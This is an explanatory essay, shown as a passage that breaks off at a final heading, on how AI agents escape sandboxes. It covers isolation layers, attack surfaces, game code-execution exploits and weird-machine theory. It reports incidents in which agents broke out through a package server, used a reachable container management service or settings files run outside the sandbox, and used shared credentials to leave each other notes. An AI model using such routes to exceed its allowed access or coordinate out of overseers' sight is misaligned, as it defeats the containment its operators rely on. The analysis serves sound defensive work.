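# How AI agents break out of sandboxes: the evidence from game glitches, hypervisor escapes, tests and incidents

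## What a sandbox is and what counts as an escape

A sandbox is an environment that is meant to limit what the program inside it can read, change or contact. Programmers have run untrusted code in sandboxes for decades, and they now use them for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by calling tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file editor. A sandbox's host is the machine and operating system it runs on. An agent escapes when it has an effect outside the sandbox that its designer wanted to prevent.

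The definition of an escape depends on what somebody intended, which is one reason people use the word for quite different events.

Anthropic's engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, sorts the ways an agent can come to do harm into three kinds: its user asks for something harmful, the model misbehaves unprompted, or an outsider attacks it, often by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection). The cause hardly matters for the design of a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox. Many agents run without a sandbox at all. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in one, but the survey was informal and drew on the author's own contacts, so the figure is weak evidence at best.

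### The agent's working loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model sends a final message, which may take hundreds of rounds.

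A coding agent might, for example, be asked to fix a bug in an online shop. The harness runs on a developer's laptop and sends the agent's commands into a container, a common kind of sandbox. The developer shares only the folder that holds the shop's code with the container, so that the agent can edit the code directly. The container's only permitted internet access is to a server that supplies software packages.

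Strictly speaking, a sandbox surrounds the commands an agent runs, not the agent itself, so a product can truthfully advertise a sandbox even though much of what the agent does happens outside it. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared protocol) have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* similarly warns that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox for individual commands does not cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that start automatically at set moments.

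Designers also disagree about where to put the harness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately keeps it outside the sandbox. In its *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the testing software sends commands into the sandbox, and nothing runs there without such a command. Anthropic at first put the whole loop inside the sandbox for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, so that no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the sandbox failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside. A harness outside the sandbox has to read whatever comes back, which makes it a point of contact. UK AISI acknowledges that a future agent might use its output to attack the harness.

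### Leaving the sandbox is not copying the model

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, which normally sit on a server in a datacenter. Codex reaches its model by sending requests over the network. An agent that breaks out of the container in the example therefore gains access to the laptop, but its model stays in the datacenter. If the developer shuts down the harness, the agent stops, although any program it has already started elsewhere may keep running.

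Stealing weights is a separate and harder task. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already taken over the model server. Even this attacker has to send a very large amount of data out through the datacenter's network, and gains little from a partial copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts the size of the weights and the predictability of a model server's normal output among the defender's advantages. The attacker's main advantage is the huge number of requests the server answers every day.

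Escaping a sandbox brings a model closer to its weights in some settings than in others. People who run a downloaded model on their own machine may have the weights and the sandbox on the same disk. AI companies keep both in-house. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), written after agents under test had broken into the company's research systems, lists tighter control of access to weights among the remedies. An escape can therefore be a step towards reaching the weights, but a report of an escape is not evidence that a model has copied itself.

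### Layers of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the program inside shares with the host. The usual ranking, from weakest to strongest, is restrictions inside a programming language, process limits, containers, and virtual machines.

Language restrictions rely on the runtime, the software that carries out the program's instructions, to block certain operations, such as opening files. Java's sandbox worked this way, and so does WebAssembly, a format for running code in web browsers. The runtime and the program share a process on the host, so one bug in the runtime can give the program all of that process's permissions.

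The operating system enforces process limits through its kernel, the core that controls memory, files and devices for every program. To open a file or contact another computer, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A process sandbox is a set of rules that determines which system calls the kernel refuses. Claude Code has one for Mac and Linux that lets the agent's commands read files but write only inside the project, and blocks network access by default. The agent still shares the kernel with the host, and it also shares the disk and the machine's other programs except where the rules prevent it.

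A container gives its programs their own files, list of running processes and network settings, so from the inside it looks like a separate computer. But all containers on a host send their system calls to the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel weakens the isolation of every one of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not regard ordinary containers as a strong boundary on their own, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Some designs put a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, so that fewer requests reach the host's. Anthropic uses one of these, gVisor, for the code that Claude runs in its chat product.

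A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a host and keeps them apart. An agent can wreck its virtual machine's kernel and still be inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine and the host share the physical hardware, the hypervisor with its simulated devices, and any folder or connection that the owner adds. Cloud companies run customers' code in microVMs, which are virtual machines cut down to the minimum so that there is less to attack.

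The ranking is a rule of thumb. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but does not place the Mac's process sandbox on the same scale, because it shares the kernel but enforces its rules from inside it. How its safety compares with theirs depends on the attack and on how well the particular product is built.

Nine years before the events of 2026, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, had gone through much the same layers with AI in view. They split containment into seven problems:

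- modelling the threat
- trading security against convenience
- choosing mechanisms
- keeping sensitive information from the AI
- human error and manipulation
- tripwires that shut the system down
- limiting the damage when one part fails

They also graded containment by how much of a burden it imposed. Light containment meant measures researchers would put up with in daily work, such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment added modest burdens, such as constant outside supervision. Heavy containment, for a superintelligent system, meant measures such as limiting the AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Almost everything people now call a sandbox is light on this scale.

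They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They concluded that a designer should stack several dissimilar layers, so that a flaw in one does not open the rest. That advice still holds, but some of their assumptions are out of date. They pictured a laboratory cluster with no internet connection, and an AI that had never seen a manual for the software around it. Today's models learn from text that includes many such manuals, and developers run them on their own laptops.

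### The network is a separate wall

None of these layers determines which computers the agent can reach over a network. A virtual machine protects the laptop it runs on, but if it has an open internet connection, the agent can still attack other people's computers. An agent in a container can damage the host even without a connection. UK AISI therefore grades host isolation and network access separately, and it also grades which tools the model has. Prasakis calls the protection around the host the south boundary. The north boundary stops the agent from sending the project's data away or attacking outsiders.

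Few coding agents can work with the network fully closed, because modern software depends on packages that other people publish. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a setup similar to the one in the example. According to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's incident, the company controlled the network separately from the container, and agents fetched packages from an internal server instead of public ones. But an internal package server runs outside the sandbox, accepts requests from inside it, and needs its own outside connection to collect packages. In July 2026, agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's server.

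A permitted route also tends to allow more than its designer intended. Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to function. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credential, and it now treats allowing an address as allowing every function available there.

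The agent in the example, then, touches the outside in four places, which together form its attack surface:

- the host's kernel, which answers every system call its commands make
- the project folder, which programs on the laptop also read
- the package server, which processes its requests and has a connection of its own
- the harness, which reads its output

The developer probably thinks the container has only two small openings, the folder and the package route. The kernel and the harness are also openings, but they are easy to forget because nobody chose to create them.

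### Three routes and a borderline case

Reports use the word "escape" for three kinds of event, and they call for different repairs.

In the classic kind of escape, the agent exploits a flaw in the kernel, the hypervisor or the package server, using unusual input to make that software do something its designers meant to prevent. If the software's maker didn't know about the flaw at the time, it is called a zero-day. This kind of escape can happen even if every setting is correct. Until the flaw is patched, the operator can only hope that another layer of defense will contain the agent.

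In a misconfiguration, the software works as documented, but someone has configured it with a way out of the sandbox. Suppose the developer in the example gives the container access to the service that manages containers on the laptop. That service can start a new container with the whole disk attached, so anyone who can send it commands controls the host. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found a management service that testers had left reachable in this way. The operator, not the software's maker, is responsible for fixing the problem by changing the setting.

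In the remaining route, the agent stays inside the sandbox and obeys every rule, but a trusted program outside acts on what it wrote. Besides source code, project folders hold settings that tell an editor or a version-control tool which programs to start. The developer's editor, which runs outside the container, may follow these settings as soon as it opens the folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in four coding products, and in almost every case the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly. The assumption that failed was that an agent that can write only inside the project cannot affect the host. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, interprets the series the same way and traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a file path, when the effect depends on what the name refers to later.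 The repairs are to require approval before an agent writes these settings files, or to put the outside program under the same restrictions as the agent.

This counts as an escape under the definition above, because the designer wanted to keep the agent from running programs on the host and the agent ran them anyway. Google accepted two of the reports, both about its Antigravity editor, as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to trick a user or get them to trust a poisoned project. That reasoning is reasonable if the worry is outside attackers, but weaker if the worry is the model itself, because then nobody has to poison a project.

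The borderline case is an agent that uses access it was given for something beyond its task. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents had a shared credential for the package server so that they could fetch software. The credential also let them store files there, and they began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI wrote in its report that the message board itself required no exploit. One can argue that this was no escape, because the agents had permission to store files. But OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, and they ended up exchanging requests and information. Whether this counts as an escape depends on whether the sandbox's boundary is defined by what OpenAI permitted or by what it intended. It seems best to treat such cases separately, since they reveal less about an agent's skill at breaking software than about how it will use the access it has.

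### Capture the flag, and the agent's head start

Much of the evidence about escapes comes from capture the flag, a security exercise in which the player has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, that should be out of reach unless some defence fails. Scoring is clear-cut because the player either produces the string or does not. To test for escapes, the examiner puts the flag on the host, outside the container. Marchand and colleagues do this in their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, and run the whole exercise inside a virtual machine. In other exercises, the task is to exploit a particular program, and the player isn't asked to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of this kind in July 2026. Both kinds of test produce headlines about escaping AI, but escaping is the assigned task only in SandboxEscapeBench.

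Agents also start further along than other intruders. An intruder normally starts outside a computer system and must first find a way to make it run instructions, such as a flaw in a public website, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. Much of ordinary defence goes into preventing that first step. An agent doesn't need to take it, because code execution inside the container is, as Marchand and colleagues put it, "granted by design". The developer in the example gave that permission at the outset because the agent has to run the shop's tests to find out whether it has fixed the bug. The same permission lets the agent write a program, read the error message and try again for as long as the harness keeps the loop going.

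## Case histories: video games reprogrammed from the controller

Someone playing a console game starts with far less access than a coding agent. The designer lets the player press buttons, and no button is supposed to run a program. Players have still made several unmodified games run instructions they chose, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. The players have published their methods, and the machines are small enough that an outsider can follow what went wrong.

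### MissingNo. and the sixth item

Pokémon Red and Blue are 1990s games about catching creatures, made for Nintendo's Game Boy handheld. The programmers put the name MissingNo., short for "missing number", in 39 unused places in the games' list of creatures. Players were never supposed to meet a creature with that name.

The Cutting Room Floor's *Pokémon Red and Blue/MissingNo*, a page on a wiki about leftover material in games, explains how players encounter MissingNo. While an old man demonstrates how to catch a creature, the game changes the player's name to "OLD MAN" and stores the real name in the table that normally lists the wild creatures nearby. This does no harm if the next area overwrites the table, but one island has no list of its own, and a strip of its coast still triggers encounters. If a player flies straight there after the demonstration, the game reads the letters of the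 player's name as the numbers of the creatures that appear.

The encounter with MissingNo. became famous because it multiplies the sixth item in the player's bag. For each creature, the game keeps a bit that records whether the player has seen it. MissingNo. is number 0 in the game's catalogue, and when the game calculates where its bit belongs, the result wraps round, like an odometer running backwards past zero. The game ends up with a location well beyond the other bits, in the byte that holds the quantity of the sixth item.

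A byte has eight bits and can hold any whole number from 0 to 255. Bulbapedia's *Pokédex flags* explains that the misplaced flag is the top bit, which is worth 128. If the quantity is below 128, that bit is off, and switching it on adds 128, so one item becomes 129 and 99 items become 227. If the quantity is already 128 or more, the bit is on and nothing changes.

The designers had planned for stacks of 1 to 99, which leaves more than half of the byte's values without a planned meaning. The game does something with them anyway:

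| Quantity stored | Planned? | What the game does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | Yes | Displays the number correctly |
| 100 to 254 | No | Prints a stray picture where a digit should be |
| 255 | No | Also takes it for the end of the item list when moving items |

The 255 in the last row does the most damage. A single encounter can't produce it from a normal stack, since 99 + 128 is 227. But a player can use items until 127 are left, then meet MissingNo. again to get 127 + 128 = 255. According to Bulbapedia's *Item duplication glitch*, the game also uses 255 to mark the end of the item list. When the player throws an item away, the game moves the items below it up one place and stops at the first 255 it reads, whether that number ends the list or counts potions. It still subtracts one from its total of items, so the total no longer matches the list's real contents.

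With enough repetition, the total reaches 0 while there are still items in the bag. If another character then takes an item, the total drops to −1, which a byte stores as 255. The player can now scroll through 255 places in a bag meant to have 20. The extra places show the contents of adjacent memory as items, including the player's money, position on the map and rival's name. Bulbapedia's *Item underflow* counts 470 bytes that the player can read and rewrite by swapping and discarding these "items". The player can change the bytes but can't yet make the processor run them as code.

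In Pokémon Yellow, a later version, the programmers cleared the table of creatures and stopped the coast from triggering encounters. This blocked the usual way to reach MissingNo. but did not fix the faulty flag calculation. Players found other glitches that produce a creature with the number 0, and they still get the 128 items.

### Super Mario World

The Super Nintendo stores four numbers for each piece of a moving object that it draws: a horizontal position, a vertical position, a picture number and some display settings. Nothing in the console marks these numbers as data, so if the processor ever starts executing that part of memory, it reads them as instructions.

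*Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) describes a glitch that makes the processor run object positions as code. Hitting a flying question-mark block in an unusual way makes the game create an object with an ID number that no real object has. The game still looks up the routine for that object but gets a wrong address, and the processor jumps into the memory that stores object positions. What happens next depends on where objects are on the screen.

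Masterjun needed to write only one instruction, a jump to the memory where the console records which buttons are being pressed. That instruction took three particular numbers in a row. Positions could supply two of them, but the third had to be a picture number, and a switch that Mario can carry happened to have the right one. To get the switch into the right place in memory, Masterjun had to fill other places with five copies of Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides, and later sacrifice four of them. After the jump, the console reads each button as one bit of an instruction, so anyone holding the controllers can program it.

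The 2013 run used this to jump to the closing credits and took 1 minute 40 seconds. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, January 2014) kept almost the same opening but then loaded new programs through the controllers. The recording lasts 2 minutes 25 seconds and ends with playable versions of Pong and Snake running inside Super Mario World.

The recording premiered on a real Super Nintendo at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity marathon, according to TASVideos (2014), the site that publishes such recordings. Hackaday reported that the cartridge was unmodified and that adapters gave the console the input of eight controllers. A small device plugged into the controller ports supplied the recorded button presses each time the console read them. No human could have pressed those buttons in time. The input was ordinary only in that it came through the port meant for it and in the format the console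 accepts.

A player called antaasas had used the same glitch before, but Masterjun found that the earlier run relied on a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the console on a PC. Using the real console mattered as evidence because an exploit that works on an imitation of a system may depend on a flaw in the imitation.

### Super Mario Bros. 3 and Pokémon

Players have also reprogrammed games with quite different bugs. In Super Mario Bros. 3, touching a glitched invisible block makes the game write outside the memory for its scenery. The processor then ends up running, as if they were instructions, the numbers that record where the enemies are and how they are walking. Lord Tom, whose account TASVideos (2016) published, arranged ten of those numbers into a tiny program that reads the controllers, and used it to load larger programs. These let Mario walk on the ceiling and change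 costume at will.

Lord Tom also describes the limits of this "total control". Most of the game's code and graphics sit in read-only chips on the cartridge, which no sequence of buttons can alter. The game discards impossible button combinations, such as left and right together, which leaves 144 of each controller's 256 states usable. This check was part of the software that the player had just taken over, so it could be replaced. One of the first programs Lord Tom loaded was an input routine without it.

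In *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack*, McIntyre wrote a program inside Pokémon Yellow by buying and storing items. The game records each item as two numbers, a type and a quantity, and McIntyre chose items whose numbers also worked as Game Boy instructions. The first program took about 92 numbers, half of which served only to keep the item list valid. To start it, McIntyre overwrote an address that the game periodically uses to run a routine check. McIntyre thinks the run would have been impossible if the corrupted list had not been able to reach that address. McIntyre contrasts the game with chess, in which no series of legal moves can change the rules.

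One step in the preparation, resetting the console in the middle of a save, was not a button press in the game. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter did the same with Pokémon Red in *Pokémon Plays Twitch*. That game protects most of its saved data with checksums, which are values used to detect damage, but the number of creatures the player carries has no checksum. A reset within the right window of about 20 milliseconds leaves that number at 255.

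Of these cases, the one by Cecil and colleagues most resembles an escape. They ran Pokémon Red in a Super Game Boy, an adapter that lets a Super Nintendo play Game Boy cartridges. The Game Boy game is a guest on the larger console and can send it a set of documented commands, for example to add a coloured border. The team first took over the game by entering data through its normal controls. They named a character, at 3 to 7 bytes a minute, then rearranged creatures and items, at about 30 bytes a second, using each stage to build a faster way of entering the next. They then used the documented commands to get into the Super Nintendo's working memory and installed a program there that showed live messages from an internet chat. A hypervisor's simulated devices occupy a similar position, since they take requests from a guest and act on them outside it.

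### How players found the glitches

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, do much of the searching. *Linux Journal*'s *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* starts its history of tool-assisted speedruns in 2003, when a video of someone called Morimoto finishing Super Mario Bros. 3 in 11 minutes circulated online. Such a run is a list of button presses that its maker assembles in an emulator. The emulator can advance the game by one frame, a sixtieth of a second. It can also save the whole console's state and return to it at any time, so a failed attempt loses very little work.

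TASVideos records how many times a run's maker went back to a saved state. The count is 45,875 for Masterjun's 2013 run and 7,536 for the 2014 run, which is presumably lower because the opening already existed. Each count covers a single recording and excludes the work of finding the glitch, which players had done more than a year before Masterjun finished the 2013 run.

McIntyre automated part of the job with programs that started from a saved state, tried different combinations of buttons and kept whatever had the desired effect, such as the quickest way to walk to a shop. That seems to have been unusual. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) stress in *We Call This Controller Skip* that people make tool-assisted runs by hand, without AI search.

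The people who reprogrammed these games all built on other people's work. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) notes that speedrunners look for glitches and share them with their community, and the credits on the famous runs support this. Lord Tom knew almost nothing about the console's machine language at the start, and the run relied on two public reference sites and on Southbird, who had translated the whole game back into readable, commented instructions. Cecil and colleagues trace their exploit to McIntyre's, and McIntyre's to earlier finds by other people.

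Cook and colleagues also explain that ordinary testing misses so much because testers look for errors that spoil the game for a player, while a glitch that is useful to a speedrunner may look harmless. Players often discover such glitches by accident and only later see how to use them. A tester who saw a smudge next to the number of potions would probably have reported it as a display problem or not reported it at all.

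### What an AI agent has too

An agent has most of these advantages. It can repeat a dull experiment thousands of times, and an operator can run many agents at once. Its training also gives it much of the shared knowledge.

It is uncertain whether an agent would have an equivalent of the emulator, which lets players freeze and rewind a game. If anyone can download the software that enforces the sandbox, an agent may be able to install a copy inside the sandbox and crash it repeatedly. It normally can't freeze and rewind the real host, where a failed attempt may leave a log entry or crash the sandbox with the agent's work in it.

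There is some direct evidence that a model can lower the skill needed to use a known exploit, though not that it can find a new one. In July 2026 a player published a Super Mario World run of 2 hours 42 minutes that rewrites the game's music, graphics and text as it goes. IgorOliveira66X (2026), in *Submission #10588*, used ChatGPT to write code, search the readable version of the game for routines and analyse logs of what the processor had done. The author says this only saved time, turning hours or days into minutes, but the rest of the account suggests that it did more. IgorOliveira66X began the project without understanding some basics of code execution, and says that ChatGPT wrote all the code for installing new music, which the author doesn't fully understand. The run relied on an old exploit of Masterjun's, and the author did the playing and testing, reloading saved states 74,172 times.

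Work like Southbird's is also getting easier. Astbury (2026), in *From 8086 to AI*, worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to rebuild a 1989 shooting game for the web browser. Without source code, they had to identify the routines and data structures from the machine code in the original 123,496-byte program file. In July 2026 the network programmer Glenn Fiedler warned game studios that AI can now find the security bugs in their code (Takahashi, 2026, *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*).

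*SPEEDRUNBENCH*, a recent benchmark by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, tests AI agents on speedrunning. It lets them edit a complete list of button presses, replay it, read the result and try again, much as a human maker of speedruns does. The agents came close to the human records on the simplest games. In Pokémon Blue, which they played live, the best agent (Claude Opus 5) took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, against a human record of about 40,435. I would not conclude much about sandboxes from this either way, because the benchmark scores speed and an agent can do well on it without corrupting any memory.

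Cook and colleagues expected AI to find glitch hunting hard, partly because researchers usually limit game-playing programs to a short list of sensible moves. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 change the graphics settings several times during a run, but Cook and colleagues knew of no game-playing AI that could open a settings menu. This obstacle comes from the research set-up, and a coding agent with a shell doesn't face it because it can type any command.

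### Where the comparison breaks down

The consoles had almost no internal defences. A modern operating system can mark a region of memory as data that the processor must not run, which would have stopped Masterjun at the jump into the object positions. The consoles also had no kernel between the game and the hardware, so one bug in the game gave the player access to all the working memory. By contrast, an agent that corrupts a program inside its sandbox has gained little, because it could already run code there.

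Marking memory as data would not have stopped every such run. Felipe Lopes de Freitas's run, which inspired McIntyre, finishes Pokémon Yellow in 1 minute 36 seconds without adding a new program. It rearranges the map's exits as if they were items until the front door of the player's house leads to the end of the game. The game's own code then uses the altered destination number. An agent relies on much the same thing when it writes a settings file for an editor outside the sandbox to apply.

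The designers also had no reason to expect an attack. A player who cheats in a single-player game harms nobody else, and the few checks in these games, such as the checksums, guarded against accidents. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2024 paper, sorts glitches in old games using a scheme made for security flaws, including one class for programs that don't check their input enough. The mistakes are therefore of familiar kinds, but we can't tell from these games how often such mistakes survive in software that people have reviewed and attacked for years.

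The players could also work on the same code for years. Nobody can patch a cartridge that has already been sold, and Masterjun's 2013 glitch was still the entry point for the 2026 run. These games are also close to deterministic, so the same button presses from the same starting state give the same result. A sandbox's host, by contrast, runs other programs and receives updates, and someone may be watching it.

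The cases do establish that a program can accept only permitted input, through the one channel its designer provided, and still end up running the sender's instructions. Listing the buttons a player can press therefore doesn't tell the designer everything those presses can make the game do. Security researchers call the unintended computer that the player programs a "weird machine".

We can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, even for games, because players publish the runs that work and there is no matching list of games they tried and failed to break. Players put enormous effort into speedrunning, mostly on their favourite games. Cook and colleagues count 2.4 million registered users and more than 5.4 million runs on the main speedrunning site. A game without a known exploit may be well built, or players may not have liked it enough to put in the effort to break it.

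## Theory: why programs can reach more states than their designers intended

The glitches in Pokémon and Super Mario World differ in most of their details, and modern computers block many of the tricks that players used. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien gives a general account of what such cases share. He starts by defining a bug, which is harder than it sounds because calling a program faulty requires some idea of what a correct version would do.

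### The intended machine and the real one

Dullien describes the faultless version as a finite-state machine and calls it the intended finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state and the output for each state and input. In principle, a finite-state machine can describe any program on a real computer, though it may need an enormous number of states. The intended machine usually exists only in the designer's head or in an incomplete specification, and by definition it has no bugs.

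What the designer actually has is a general-purpose computer. Its state consists of everything in its memory plus the line of the program that it will execute next. The program makes the computer imitate the intended machine, as an emulator imitates a console. Each intended state corresponds to one or more states of the computer, but many states of the computer correspond to no intended state. Dullien sorts them into three groups that don't overlap:

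- Sane states represent a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur while the program carries out an intended change in several steps. From here the computer always arrives at the intended next state, whatever further input it receives, and it outputs nothing on the way.
- Weird states are all the rest, and they have no meaning in the design.

Programming mistakes are probably the most common way into a weird state, but a hardware fault that flips a bit or a damaged copy of the program on disk can also cause one. The program usually cannot detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying the rules its designer wrote for sane states. Each new input then turns one weird state into another, and whoever sends the inputs chooses the steps of a computation that nobody designed. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the program's intended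 transitions operate on weird states. Its instructions are the inputs, as they were when players programmed Super Mario World through the controllers.

Many weird states are harmless, like the stray picture next to a number of potions. Dullien separates these from the dangerous ones with a security property, which is a statement about the intended machine's sequences of states, inputs and outputs. The property is part of the specification and may involve probabilities. For a sandbox, the property might be that no command from inside ever changes a file outside the project folder.

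Exploitation then means choosing a suitable sane state, moving from it into a weird state, and sending inputs that drive the weird machine until a security property is violated. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that causes this violation. The definition doesn't require the attacker to run any code of their own.

### A door lock stored in one byte

Suppose the designer of an electronic door lock intends four states: locked, unlocked, open, and blocked after too many wrong codes. The lock's chip stores the current state in one byte, as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The security property is that the bolt withdraws only after someone enters the right code. Of the byte's 256 possible values, 252 have no meaning. (The transitory states involve the rest of the chip, for example the moment when the motor has started but the program has not yet updated the byte.)

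The existence of 252 unintended values does not by itself show that the lock can fail. If the program writes only the four intended values and nothing else can change the byte, the others never occur. If a fault can put one of them there, the result depends on how the designer wrote the next step. A program that holds the bolt for 0 and 3 and releases it for anything else will open the door for all 252 values, while one that releases the bolt only for 1 and 2 and resets everything else to "locked" will keep it shut.

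The lock can fail even if the byte never takes a meaningless value. If a fault flips the lowest bit of 0, the byte becomes 1 and the door unlocks. The designer could prevent this by choosing four values that differ from one another in at least two bits. A single flip would then always produce a meaningless value, which the program could detect and reset.

Security depends on reachability, meaning whether some sequence of inputs and faults available to the attacker leads from a sane state to one in which the security property fails. In an earlier talk, Dullien (2011) said that the number of possible states explodes once memory is corrupted, but that most transitions between them crash the program. An attacker can still succeed, because only one path has to work. People program ordinary processors even though most instructions would crash them at any given moment.

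### Two versions of a secret-keeping program

Dullien's worked example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. When anyone sends a stored password, the program returns its secret and deletes the pair. Dullien defines security as a game in which the defender stores a random secret under a random password, and the attacker sends inputs before and after. The program is secure if the attacker can't do better than guess. Both numbers have 32 bits, so after *n* inputs the attacker's chance of having obtained the secret must be at most *n*/2³², where 2³² is about 4.3 billion.

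One version of the program keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. The other, faster version stores each pair in a record with a link, a number giving the location of the next record. It keeps one chain of used records and one of free ones. Both versions imitate the same intended machine, so in ordinary use they would differ only in speed.

The attacker in the example may pause the program once, at any moment, and flip one bit of memory. The attacker may choose any bit outside seven cells that stand for the processor's registers (its small internal stores). Dullien deliberately made this attacker unrealistically strong, because a program that withstands it will also withstand weaker attackers of the same kind.

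The linked version fails because one flipped bit can make a link point one cell too far. The program then reads its records out of alignment and treats a secret as a password. When it cleans up afterwards, it overwrites the defender's password with a number that the attacker can predict. A defence that checks the order of execution (control-flow integrity) would detect nothing, because the program executes only its own instructions, in an order its designer allowed.

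The array version withstands a flip. The flip might change a password or secret that the attacker already knew, but the attacker could have done that anyway by withdrawing the pair and storing an altered one. If it changes a password the attacker didn't know, the attacker doesn't know the new one either. A flip might also leave two pairs with the same password, or a pair with one half set to zero. These last two are weird states, but from them the program can only move to another state of these two kinds or return to a sane state, and the attacker gains almost nothing.

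For every case, Dullien shows that an attacker without the flip could get at least the same outputs with no more than 10,000 extra inputs. Most of these inputs fill up to 4,999 places in the array and then empty them, so that a new pair lands in the right cell. The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and together those guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success. Dullien concludes that the attacker gains less than one bit of advantage, where one bit would double the odds. Strictly, the argument supports this only for attacks of 10,000 inputs or more, because in a shorter attack the extra guesses could more than double a very small chance.

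The proof also rests on several assumptions. Dullien assumes but does not prove that the array version is secure when nobody corrupts its memory. The list of changes a flip can cause comes from inspecting the program, which is feasible because the program has only 45 lines. The attacker gets only one flip and cannot alter the program, which the model keeps separate from the data. The security property covers only the program's outputs, so it excludes anything an attacker might learn from how long the program takes to answer.

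*Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), the slides of a talk on the same example, separates correctness from resistance to exploitation. A correct program cannot be put into a weird state through software alone. An unexploitable program may enter weird states, but all those that a given attacker can reach resolve harmlessly. The linked-list version could be correct and still leak its secret after one hardware fault. Its data structure, which most programmers would regard as a routine improvement in speed, made it exploitable.

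### Exploits as experiments

Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase "weird machine" to a 2009 talk, and Dullien credits it to Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) reviewed more than a decade of published attacks. Early attacks brought their own code into the target, while later ones instead strung together pieces of code already there, using each piece as one instruction. Bratus and colleagues concluded that an exploit is a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation people believed it couldn't.

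They use the Good Times hoax to show how such beliefs go out of date. This early chain letter warned that just reading a certain email would do terrible harm. Experts laughed, because plain text could not hijack a computer. Within a few years, email programs were running active code in messages, and opening an email from a stranger had become risky.

Under their remedy, language-theoretic security (LangSec), the designer defines the set of all valid inputs as a formal language and writes the code that reads input as a recogniser for exactly that language. The choice of language matters because two programs that exchange data need to interpret the data in the same way. For simple languages, an algorithm can check whether two parsers are equivalent. Above a certain level of complexity the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it in every case. Bratus and colleagues therefore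 want to rethink Postel's principle, an old rule of internet engineering that programs should be liberal in what they accept.

This advice applies to the package server and the harness around a coding agent, since both parse data that the agent can influence. It would not have protected Dullien's linked version from a flipped bit, and it doesn't help when a valid input does the damage. For example, the upload that took documents out of Claude Cowork was a well-formed request to a permitted address.

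Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on weird machines inside processors, goes further and treats exploitability as endemic to computing systems. On this view, a programmer's error is only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, and if someone fixes it, attackers will find another. According to the commentary, Spectre and Meltdown at first looked like oddities of one family of processors but turned out to belong to more than 50 families of unintended behaviour in modern chips. This is good evidence that exploitability is endemic in large, fast systems, but Dullien's array version is a tiny counterexample to the claim that all programs are exploitable.

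Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, dispute Dullien's definition because it compares a real program with an underspecified model in somebody's head. They replace that model with the program's source code, written in a high-level language whose rules define what may happen. Under their definition, an exploit is an attack on the compiled program that produces behaviour no surrounding code could produce under the source language's rules.

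This definition is more precise, but it classifies some cases oddly. Running out of memory can count as an exploit if the high-level language assumes unlimited memory. In another of their examples, an attack that prints a hard-coded password does not count, because the language never protected the password. For sandboxes, Dullien's version seems more useful despite its vagueness, since an escape is also defined by what the designer wanted to prevent.

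### Proofs whose model leaves something out

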